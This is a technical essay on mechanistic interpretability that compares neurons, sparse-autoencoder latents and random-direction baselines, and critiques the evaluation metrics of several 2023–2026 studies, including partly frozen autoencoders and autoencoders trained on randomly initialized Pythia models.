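OpenAI also started from top examples when it automatically generated descriptions of GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Most of these descriptions predicted the neurons' activity poorly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started that project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure. This low figure led many researchers to look for better units than neurons, but it doesn't show how neurons compare with random directions, which might have done even worse.

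Later in 2023, researchers developing sparse autoencoders made that comparison on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They used OpenAI's procedure to score learned latents, single neurons, random directions, principal components, and the directions found by independent component analysis, a standard way to separate mixed signals. For each unit, they ranked 64-token fragments of web text by the unit's average activation. GPT-4 described the unit from five of the top fragments, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the unit's activations on five other top fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations across all ten fragments.

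In an MLP layer, the learned latents scored higher than both neurons and random directions. The dictionary had 2,048 latents for 2,048 neurons, so it had no advantage in size. Roughly the first 30 principal components were easy to describe, but the rest did no better than neurons.

The latents had another advantage. The encoder adds a constant, called the bias, before the ReLU, and this bias was almost always negative. A latent therefore fired only when its projection was large enough, which cut out weak, noisy activations. The neurons and random directions had no such threshold. Two controls tested whether the threshold explained the result. Latents with the bias removed still scored clearly higher than neurons and random directions. Giving random directions a ReLU and a negative bias of proportional size did not noticeably improve their scores. The learned directions themselves must therefore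 account for much of the difference.

The bias can both raise and lower the combined score, so its effect is hard to infer from that score. It removes noise, which makes the unit easier to describe. But the random fragments had to include some variation in the unit's activation. If a unit fires only on prices, a random fragment in which it fires probably contains prices too, so that fragment is harder to distinguish from the top fragments.

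The combined score was more misleading in the residual stream. By that score, the learned latents did no better than single entries, and single entries did better than random directions, although researchers had expected these two baselines to be equivalent. When the researchers scored the top fragments and the random fragments separately, the learned latents beat every baseline on both.

The combined score had rewarded units for following the topic of a whole fragment. For example, some entries of the residual stream stay high throughout a passage of mostly numbers. The description "numeric values" is enough to distinguish that passage from random text, even if it doesn't help predict which tokens have the highest activations.

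Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose the first unit is an entry that averages 10 in the top fragments and 0 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Its description leads GPT-3.5 to predict exactly 10 for every token in the top fragments and 0 for every token in the random ones. The second unit is a latent that fires at a fixed strength on one token in ten in the top fragments and never in the random ones. Its description correctly identifies half of the tokens on which the latent fires and never predicts firing on any other token.

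| Unit | Correlation over all ten fragments | Variation explained within top fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Entry that follows the topic | 0.98 | None |
| Latent that fires on particular tokens | 0.70 | About half (correlation 0.69) |

The combined score ranks the entry far above the latent, although only the latent's description helps predict individual tokens. A researcher who wants to know which passages a unit responds to could reasonably use the combined score. The separate scores are better for explaining what a model does token by token.

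Single entries in Pythia's residual stream scored higher than random directions on the combined score. This suggests that the model's representations align with the stream's own axes to some extent, at least for properties that last for a whole passage. The evidence is limited, since the researchers scored only 40 to 150 units of each kind in one small model, and they described their findings as preliminary.

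### The return to neurons in 2026

In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons in current language models are much easier to interpret than earlier results suggested. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The neurons studied are the experts' hidden units after a nonlinearity, so there is good reason to expect a privileged basis. The study includes random-direction baselines in its circuit analysis, but its headline figures are not comparisons with random directions.

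In a test of sparsity, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations for each token, set the rest to zero, and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Randomly rotating any fixed list of activations produces entries that follow a nearly Gaussian distribution. The largest 7.8% of Gaussian entries hold about 38% of the squared length, so the same rule would discard 62% of it in a rotated basis. That would probably raise the loss much more, which suggests that the neuron basis is special for this test.

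But some of this sparsity would exist without any training. If a layer has random weights and the inputs to its ReLU are Gaussian, the ReLU sets half of the values to zero, and the top 7.8% then hold about 57% of the squared length, compared with 38% for a rotated basis. Qwen uses a different nonlinearity, so its figure would differ. Even so, an advantage over a rotated basis could come partly from the architecture, and comparing the model with an untrained copy would show how much training adds.

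The figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched in each layer. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when this expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even a small share can therefore leave far too many neurons to inspect one at a time.

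In the same post, inneratom-ai also tested how much of neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the router. Neurons in an expert seem to respond to only a few kinds of token, but the router has already sorted the tokens. If an expert receives mostly legal text, even an arbitrary unit inside it will fire mostly on legal text. The test replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a simple algorithm that groups similar data points. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The post does not include this test for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

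Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The earlier comparisons give two reasons to measure this accuracy for random directions too. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions were as coherent as those for neurons, so an agent might describe them equally well. In Pythia, a description of a passage's topic was enough to distinguish it from random text. Tigges and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass by topic alone, in which they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with token-by-token predictions based on its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. A random direction could still score well on this test, but its description would have to predict its activations on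 individual tokens.

The choice of texts also matters, because a description that works on one dataset may fail on another, as happened with neuron 221. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results depend on and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

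Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is even more favourable to neurons. In preliminary audits that treated positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% of the cases had one main job. The 2023 figure was 1.7%, but the models, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then. Better tools may also find patterns in random directions that earlier tools missed, so only a comparison under the same procedure can separate an improvement in neurons from an improvement in the tools.

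Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, so inputs that seem unrelated produce the same effect. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This would show that neurons are special only if random mixtures of neurons did so much more often.

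## Sparse-autoencoder latents against random dictionaries

Many researchers turned from neurons to SAE latents because they expected a trained dictionary to contain better units than the network's own axes. One way to check this is to randomize part of the dictionary and measure how far the scores fall. Korznikov and colleagues ran this experiment in February 2026 and revised their conclusions in November. They report that SAEs with random parts match fully trained ones on three standard tests. The strength of this evidence depends on which part was random in each test.

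### Three partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of a sparse autoencoder in which either the encoder's rows or the decoder's columns stayed at or near their random starting values. The encoder's rows control when latents fire, and the decoder's columns are what the latents write to the reconstruction.

| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE still learns |
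|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction of every column | The whole encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each column: its cosine with its random start must stay at 0.8 or above | The whole encoder, and the columns within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The direction of every row | The decoder, and the threshold above which each latent fires |

None of these is a fully random dictionary. Training can make a latent selective even if its decoder column stays fixed, because the encoder learns to fire the latent on tokens where adding the column reduces the reconstruction error. If a random column points slightly towards the direction for legal text, firing on legal text will often reduce the error.

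Probing and auto-interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire, so the decoder columns do not directly affect them. In those two tests, the frozen encoder is the only baseline whose units are random directions with a threshold. In both decoder baselines, the encoder rows that determine when latents fire were fitted to 500 million tokens of web text.

The SAEs read activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Each has 32 latents per activation dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. All versions started from the same random values and trained on the same data in the same order. The two main designs were BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations in a batch so that a chosen number of latents fires per token on average, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent. The average number of latents firing per token ranged from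 80 to 320, and the scores below are for 160.

### Testing the word "match"

These results are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, with each baseline's random directions drawn as in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparisons.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
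| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract compares the trained SAE's 0.72 with a baseline's 0.69 for probing, and its 0.72 with a baseline's 0.73 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which scores 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.66 on probing. Picking the best baseline for each test is a fair way to challenge SAEs, since a trained one should beat all of them. But no single baseline in this table matches the trained SAE on both tests.

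Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for significance. Two SAE designs, three layers and five baselines (counting both ways of drawing the frozen directions) give 30 comparisons for each metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. One of the 30 comparisons was easy to win because a JumpReLU baseline on Llama failed to train and had an explained variance of zero. Still, the trained SAEs are ahead of their baselines overall, since they won at least two thirds of the comparisons on each metric and rarely lost, even if some of the gaps are small.

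**Explained variance.** The trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 43% for the frozen decoder. An explained variance of 0.57 may still seem high for random directions, but most of it requires no knowledge of the data. Suppose that activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, and that for each activation we picked the 160 best-aligned of 73,728 random directions. The squared cosine between an activation and a random direction averages 1/2,304, but for the best 160 it averages about ten times as much. Added up, their squared cosines come to

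C = 160 × 10 / 2,304 ≈ 0.69

If we add the 160 directions in proportion to their cosines and choose the best scale for the sum, it explains about C / (1 + C) = 0.41 of the squared length. The frozen decoder with evenly drawn columns reached 0.43. A random dictionary of this size would therefore do almost as well on pure noise.

The probing test trains a classifier on only the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a sentiment. Korznikov and colleagues describe the frozen decoder's score as 4% lower than the trained SAE's, but guessing scores 0.50. The trained SAE scores 0.221 above chance and the frozen decoder 0.192, which is 87% as much. The frozen encoder, whose units are random, unlike the frozen decoder's, scores 62% as far above chance as the trained SAE.

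The gap also varies by layer. For JumpReLU, it is almost zero at layer 12 (0.704 against 0.702 for a frozen decoder), but at layer 19 the trained SAE reaches 0.813 and its best baseline 0.736, so the baseline keeps only 75% of the gain over guessing. For BatchTopK, the layer-12 gap of 0.029 is below the 0.035 that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, considers necessary to tell two single runs of this test apart, so it is weak evidence either for or against an advantage.

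The gap to the frozen decoder at layer 12 grows from 2.9 points with one latent to 5.2 points with five. A single random latent does so well partly because the dictionary is large, but size helps less if the probe also needs second and third latents that add new information.

**Auto-interpretability.** For each SAE, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents that fire at least once in a million tokens. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 excerpts, then used the description to predict which of 100 new excerpts activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one averaged 0.88. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

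The abstract's comparison of 0.90 with 0.87 hides this large difference. A latent of the soft-frozen SAE can fire on a learned pattern, so its high score does not show that random units are easy to describe. Some random units are easy to describe, however, since one latent of the frozen encoder fired on the names of sports teams. This is a reason not to judge any SAE by a few striking examples.

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Given a prompt about Paris, it replaces some of the latents' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. A trained mask determines which latents to replace. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts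 stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it preserves the other facts but never changes the intended one.

| BatchTopK, causal editing | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

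At layer 19 and on Llama, even the trained SAE barely beats making no edit, so a near-tie there shows only that the edits hardly worked with any dictionary. At layer 12, where the edits did work, the frozen decoder achieves about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5 and the frozen encoder about two thirds, while only the soft-frozen decoder achieves all of it. On Llama, too, the trained SAEs significantly beat every fully frozen baseline on editing, but never the soft-frozen one. The claim that random parts are good enough for editing therefore depends on how random the soft-frozen columns are.

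### How far a soft-frozen column can turn

Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen decoder after observing the training of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder columns were still close to their random initial values. They suspected that SAEs might score well through lazy training, in which tiny adjustments to random directions improve the score without finding any features.

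In support, they point out that a column of the soft-frozen SAE can point exactly along a feature only if its random initial direction already has a cosine of at least 0.8 with that feature, which is practically impossible for any of the 73,728 columns. They conclude that the SAE must get its scores without learning meaningful feature directions.

The point about the starts is right, but it concerns only perfect alignment. Let w₀ be a column's random start and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training may turn the column into

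w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 f

This vector has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with w₀ is 0.8, so the constraint permits it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Since f was any direction perpendicular to w₀, the column can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any of them. If the start has a small cosine c with the feature, the column can reach

0.8c + 0.6 √(1 − c²)

The best of 73,728 random starts has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature, so at least one column can reach 0.67.

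In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is very large, about 29 standard deviations out for a random direction. In the law example with class averages 10 standard deviations apart, a direction with this cosine would classify 99.9% of texts correctly, compared with 67% for the best of 73,728 random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, but these leave plenty of room too:

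| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Largest turn | Cosine within reach for a perpendicular feature | Accuracy in the law example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.60 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.44 | 98.5% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 94% |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 50% |

The random part of the column adds error when the latent writes to the reconstruction. To add one unit of f, the latent also has to add 1.33 units of w₀. Several latents firing together can reduce this error relative to f. Suppose four columns with different starts all turn towards f and their latents fire together. Their components along f add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and combine to only 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The sum then has a cosine of 2.4 / √(2.4² + 1.6²) = 0.83 with f, although no single column exceeds 0.67.

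The encoder rows don't have this limit. A row can point exactly along f, so a latent can detect f far better than its decoder column can write it. The argument is therefore much weaker when applied to probing and auto-interpretability, because neither depends on the columns.

A turn of up to 37 degrees is also more than a tiny adjustment. After 10% of training, the columns of the ordinary JumpReLU SAE had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting directions, and its explained variance was 0.82. The soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE ended with an explained variance of 0.79. By these two measures, it resembles an ordinary SAE stopped early more than a random dictionary.

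None of this proves that the soft-frozen columns turned towards features. Since all versions began with the same random values, researchers could check by comparing how each column moved in the soft-frozen SAE and in the ordinary one. If the directions were similar, the soft-frozen SAE learned part of the same dictionary. If they were unrelated and the editing scores still tied, the original argument would be much stronger.

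At the limit of 0.8, the random start makes up 64% of a column's squared length, and the edits work as well as before. For now, this tie on editing supports only the narrower claim that a good editing score is no evidence that a dictionary's columns point precisely along the model's features.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features with varying strengths. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, 20 of which fired at a time, to match the number of features and how many were active in each activation. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder column was above 0.8.

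When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.67 but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. By the same calculation as for the frozen decoder, an untrained dictionary could explain almost as much of these activations. The best 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions have squared cosines of about eight times the average, so C = 20 × 8 / 100 = 1.6, and the estimated explained variance, C / (1 + C), is 0.62. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence of recovery when the dictionary is this large for its dimension.

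In a more realistic version, some features appeared in one activation out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. Explained variance rose to 0.71. JumpReLU recovered 7% of the features and BatchTopK 9%, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages weight every feature equally, but with this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences.

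A TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation instead of 20 on average, did much better. It recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common and 43% when frequencies varied. If those 43% were the most common features, they account for nearly 99% of the activity. A fourth design, Matryoshka, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, recovered 0.03% in the equal-frequency test.

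Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction objective is to blame, because it rewards any sparse code that rebuilds the input. The TopK result suggests this explanation is incomplete. TopK and BatchTopK both minimise reconstruction error with a fixed limit on active latents, yet one found nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. How the limit is enforced must therefore matter a great deal, at least on these data.

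They discount the TopK result because partly frozen TopK SAEs also score close to trained ones on Gemma. But if the standard metrics do not measure whether an SAE has found features, close scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test, *SynthSAEBench*, in which features correlate and form hierarchies. They also found that latents can be poor even when reconstruction is good. In the revised version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this test and measured recovery by averaging each feature's highest cosine similarity with any column. TopK reached 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. The other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50, although they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

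### From a verdict on autoencoders to one on metrics

The two versions of the paper draw different conclusions from the same main scores. The February abstract ended by suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", and a short summary posted alongside it called them "barely better than random baselines". The revised abstract concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features", and it limits the claim of 7–9% recovery to three of the four designs. The change is smaller than it looks, because the February paper already ended with the hope that readers would not treat it as a verdict on SAEs in general.

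The revised conclusion fits the evidence better. When a partly random SAE scores as well as a trained one, either the trained SAE learned little of value or the test doesn't detect what it learned. The scores alone don't show which. Even the revised wording is rather broad, since the trained SAEs differed from every baseline in explained variance and from the fully frozen ones in editing at layer 12. Korznikov and colleagues now give more careful advice, which is to train all three baselines alongside any new SAE, repeat the runs with several random seeds, and assess the gaps on each metric separately instead of as a single pass or fail.

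If the metrics are at fault, better ones should clearly separate trained SAEs from random ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for such metrics using SAEs trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. Their baseline was an SAE with entirely random weights, and most of the metrics they tried could not reliably distinguish it from a trained one. Two metrics could, both using attributes that people had marked in the images.

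The first metric measures how well latents match an attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird. A concept may span several latents, so the method builds a small group. It picks the latent that best matches the images with the attribute, sets aside the images on which that latent fires, and repeats the search on the rest until adding a latent no longer improves the match. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires, and the score is the F1 between the group's activity and the human labels. To correct for the advantage of larger dictionaries, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of a random SAE put through the same procedure.

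The second metric uses pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and a striped one. The latents matched to stripes should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. This guards against latents that merely respond to something that tends to occur with stripes. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents often responded less reliably to the changed attribute.

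An SAE with entirely random weights is easier to beat than one with a trained encoder, so these results do not contradict those of Korznikov and colleagues. The results also show that training an SAE can produce differences that many common metrics miss. A useful next step would be to score the three partly frozen baselines on annotated concepts as well.

### Clinical concepts and 65,536 random directions

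*SAE-Audit* (Shen, November 2026) makes a similar comparison on a language model, with random units throughout. Shen wanted to predict from a clinical trial's written plan whether the trial would be completed or stop early, and to explain each prediction with named concepts. The concepts came from an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

To check whether the SAE was necessary, Shen replaced it with ReLU(R h), where h is the activation and R contains 65,536 random directions of length one, matching the number of units in the SAE. In both dictionaries, only the 24 strongest units per token counted as active. Shen also compared them with the 4,096 entries of the activation itself, counting the two strongest per token as active.

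Experts had annotated the entry criteria of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy or alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen used half of the trials to choose the best single unit and the other half to score it.

| | SAE latents | Random directions | Entries of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
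| Mean F1 over 167 attributes | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

This is strong evidence that training the SAE produced better single units for these attributes. Both dictionaries had the same number of candidates and were searched the same way, and no language model had to judge a description. The match was imperfect because only the average sparsity was equal, and individual units may differ in how often they fire. Shen also drew the random directions uniformly instead of matching the activations' covariance. That probably did not make them too easy to beat, since in the frozen encoders of Korznikov and colleagues, uniformly drawn rows gave higher single-latent probing scores than covariance-matched rows in five of six cases.

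The result also agrees with the frozen encoder's performance. In both studies, units with random firing patterns clearly do worse than trained latents when tested individually. The near-ties that made the February paper well known came mostly from SAEs with a trained encoder.

Shen then trained an L1-penalised probe on each set of units to predict whether a trial would be completed, and had a language model name the units that the probe used. Several tests checked the names:

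| Units used by the completion probe | Passed standard test | Passed harder test | Median correlation, harder test | Simulation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162 SAE latents | 46% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 162 random directions | 20% | 4% | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 92 entries of the activation | 25% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

In the standard test, a second language model uses only the unit's name to sort twenty passages into those on which the unit is highly active (ten) and those on which it is inactive (ten). The name passes if the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones is at least 0.7 (1 is perfect and 0 is guessing), which allows at most three mistakes. The harder test draws the ten active passages evenly from weak to strong activation, so a name that fits only the strongest examples usually fails. The next column gives the median correlation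 for this harder test.

The simulation score is the correlation between the unit's real activity on each passage and the activity the language model predicts from the unit's name. For the generation score, a language model writes passages to fit the name. The score is the probability that the unit is more active on one of these passages than on one written for another unit's name, so chance level is 0.5.

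The SAE leads in every column, but it had an advantage in this table because its 162 latents came from a list that Shen had already filtered for good names. Of 11,082 named latents, 1,772 passed an earlier test of the name, and only the 1,600 of these that described clinical content were eligible. The random directions were not filtered this way. Fewer than half of the 162 latents passed when retested on new trials, so the first test was noisy, but it still favoured latents that are easy to name. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to the random directions before the probe selects from them. The comparison with the experts' attributes does not have this problem, because its search covered the full SAE.

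The generation column shows a smaller gap than the others. An earlier version of its score was misleading because it counted only how often a unit became strongly active on passages written for its name. Random directions and entries of the activation did well, but they also became active on 36% to 66% of passages written for a different unit's name, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE latents. Shen therefore switched to a score that compares the two kinds of passage.

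The differences in naming hardly carried over to prediction. The SAE probe predicted completion with a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, against 62.9% for the random directions and 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the SAE and random probes is −1.2 to 4.9 points. When Shen fitted the SAE probe in the same way as the random one, it scored 64.0%. A probe on the activation's entries reached only 56.9%, though it used fewer units.

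A second task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol, shows a weakness of the random directions. Always predicting the median enrolment in the training data gives an average error of 382 participants.

| Units used to predict enrolment | Average error (participants) |
|---|---|
| None (training median) | 382 |
| 107 SAE latents | 363 |
| 107 random directions | 379 |
| 408 random directions | 361 |

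With 107 units each, the SAE is clearly better, and the random directions hardly improve on the median. The random directions catch up when there are almost four times as many of them. Both methods use the same activations, but each SAE latent contains more of the information relevant to enrolment. Someone who only needs the prediction could use random directions and a larger probe. The SAE's latents are the better choice, on this evidence, for an explanation based on a few concepts that a doctor can check.

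## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained complete SAEs on language models with random weights, whereas Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE and kept the language model trained. If latents from a random model are as easy to describe as latents from a trained one, a good description score isn't evidence that the model learned anything. The team posted the study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and published a revised version at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

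### Five versions of Pythia

The experiments used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, each in five conditions:

| Condition | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own values before training | Pythia's own values before training |
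| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

Heap and colleagues re-randomized each model by replacing every trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Pythia's initial weights can differ quite a lot in size from its trained weights. This may be why, in the larger models, the SAEs' total activation was closer to the trained model's after re-randomizing than at step 0, before any training.

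In the noise control, a token gets a new random vector every time it occurs, so the model receives no information about the words. No description of a latent should then predict its firing better than chance. The control checks the scoring method, but it is very easy to beat, since even a network that only passes on the token it has just read would do so.

Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 64 latents per activation dimension, which gives 262,144 latents for Pythia-6.9B. For each token, 32 latents fire. The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, then sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each sampled latent and, in the fuzzing test, judged whether marked tokens fit the description. The score is an AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

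In many settings, the scores for the randomized models were close to those for the trained model, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Detection scores showed the same pattern. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and randomized models, and often far lower for the control. The results held for SAEs with 16 to 128 latents per dimension, and when Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a billion tokens. However, they measured variation between random seeds only for Pythia-70M. Chanin has since found that standard SAE metrics vary more between seeds than researchers had assumed, so there could still be a small real difference where scores were close.

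### How many different tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of model had different latents despite the similar scores. To test this, they took the excerpts that activate a latent most strongly and worked out what share p of the latent's total activation falls on each token t in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the activation is spread:

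H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

A latent that fires only on "court" has an entropy of 0. If 40% of its activation falls on "court", 30% on "plaintiff", 20% on "statute" and 10% on "appeal", the entropy is 1.85 bits. A latent that fires equally on 400 unrelated tokens has an entropy of 8.6 bits. The published values must be on a smaller scale, since even latents that fire on many different words stay below 1, but they can be compared with each other in the same way.

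In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomized models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Heap and colleagues published both figures for two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B. The averages for three randomized or control conditions and the trained model are:

| Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
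|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each average covers only eight latents, so a difference of 0.1 in the fuzzing score may be due to chance. The entropy difference in the deeper layers is much clearer. The trained latents there range from 0.41 to 0.74, and none of the 16 latents from re-randomized models exceeds 0.16. At layer 16, for example, one trained latent fired on numbers in street addresses and scored 0.957, with an entropy of 0.414. A latent from the model with random layers and trained embeddings fired on the word "record" and scored 0.969, with an entropy of 0.001.

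A latent can have high entropy without being meaningful. In the deeper layers, the noise control has the same average entropy as the trained model, because the control's latents fire on a mix of tokens that no description fits. When Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against fuzzing score for each latent, only the trained model had latents that were high on both.

The measure can also understate what a model has learned. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical writing depends on context, but its entropy is 0, the same as that of a latent that fires on every "the".

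*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) later used token entropy to compare latents that reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start with latents that don't. Those that didn't reappear were concentrated at low entropy and often responded to punctuation, capital letters or word fragments. They were also harder to describe. Perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as common among the latents that reappeared, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a high score.

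### A high score for a wrong description

In response to the January 2025 paper, some researchers argued that the scoring method explains much of the result. A latent that fires on a single token is usually the easiest to describe, and the scoring model can apply the description by looking for that token. The average score may therefore favour the model with simpler latents. The results for the deeper layers in the table above fit this explanation.

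Some of the published latents score highly even though their descriptions seem wrong. One latent from layer 16 of a fully re-randomized model fired on the letters "cou" in all five of its published excerpts, in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". Llama described it as "polite expressions of gratitude", and it scored 0.946. Another latent, from a model with random layers, fired on the ending of "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Its description concerned the token "ol", and it scored 0.926. Llama may have been given other excerpts when it wrote these descriptions, but the descriptions could hardly have helped it score excerpts like the published ones. If the scoring model judges several excerpts together, it might score well without the description by detecting that the same fragment is marked repeatedly.

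The score also doesn't reflect large differences between SAEs on the same model. Heap and colleagues trained some very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with two latents per dimension and four firing per token. These SAEs explained clearly less variance, but their auto-interpretability scores hardly changed. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues more generally that such scores make it hard to separate the quality of a latent from the quality of its description and of the model that applies the description.

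The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, though. It gave chance-level scores for the noise control, so scoring above chance requires some consistent link between tokens and latents. Explained variance, which doesn't use a language model as a judge, was also similar for trained and randomized models.

### Why random layers leave sparse structure in place

An SAE can only reconstruct activations from a few latents if the activations have a sparse structure. Heap and colleagues suggest two ways a random network's activations could have this structure. The text may already have it and random layers may preserve it, or random layers may amplify or even create it.

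The argument for preservation starts with an input x that mixes a few active features. If z lists the strength of each feature, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions, then

x = D z + noise

Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

W x = (W D) z + W × noise

The list z is unchanged. Only the directions are different, so the result is still a mixture of the same few features.

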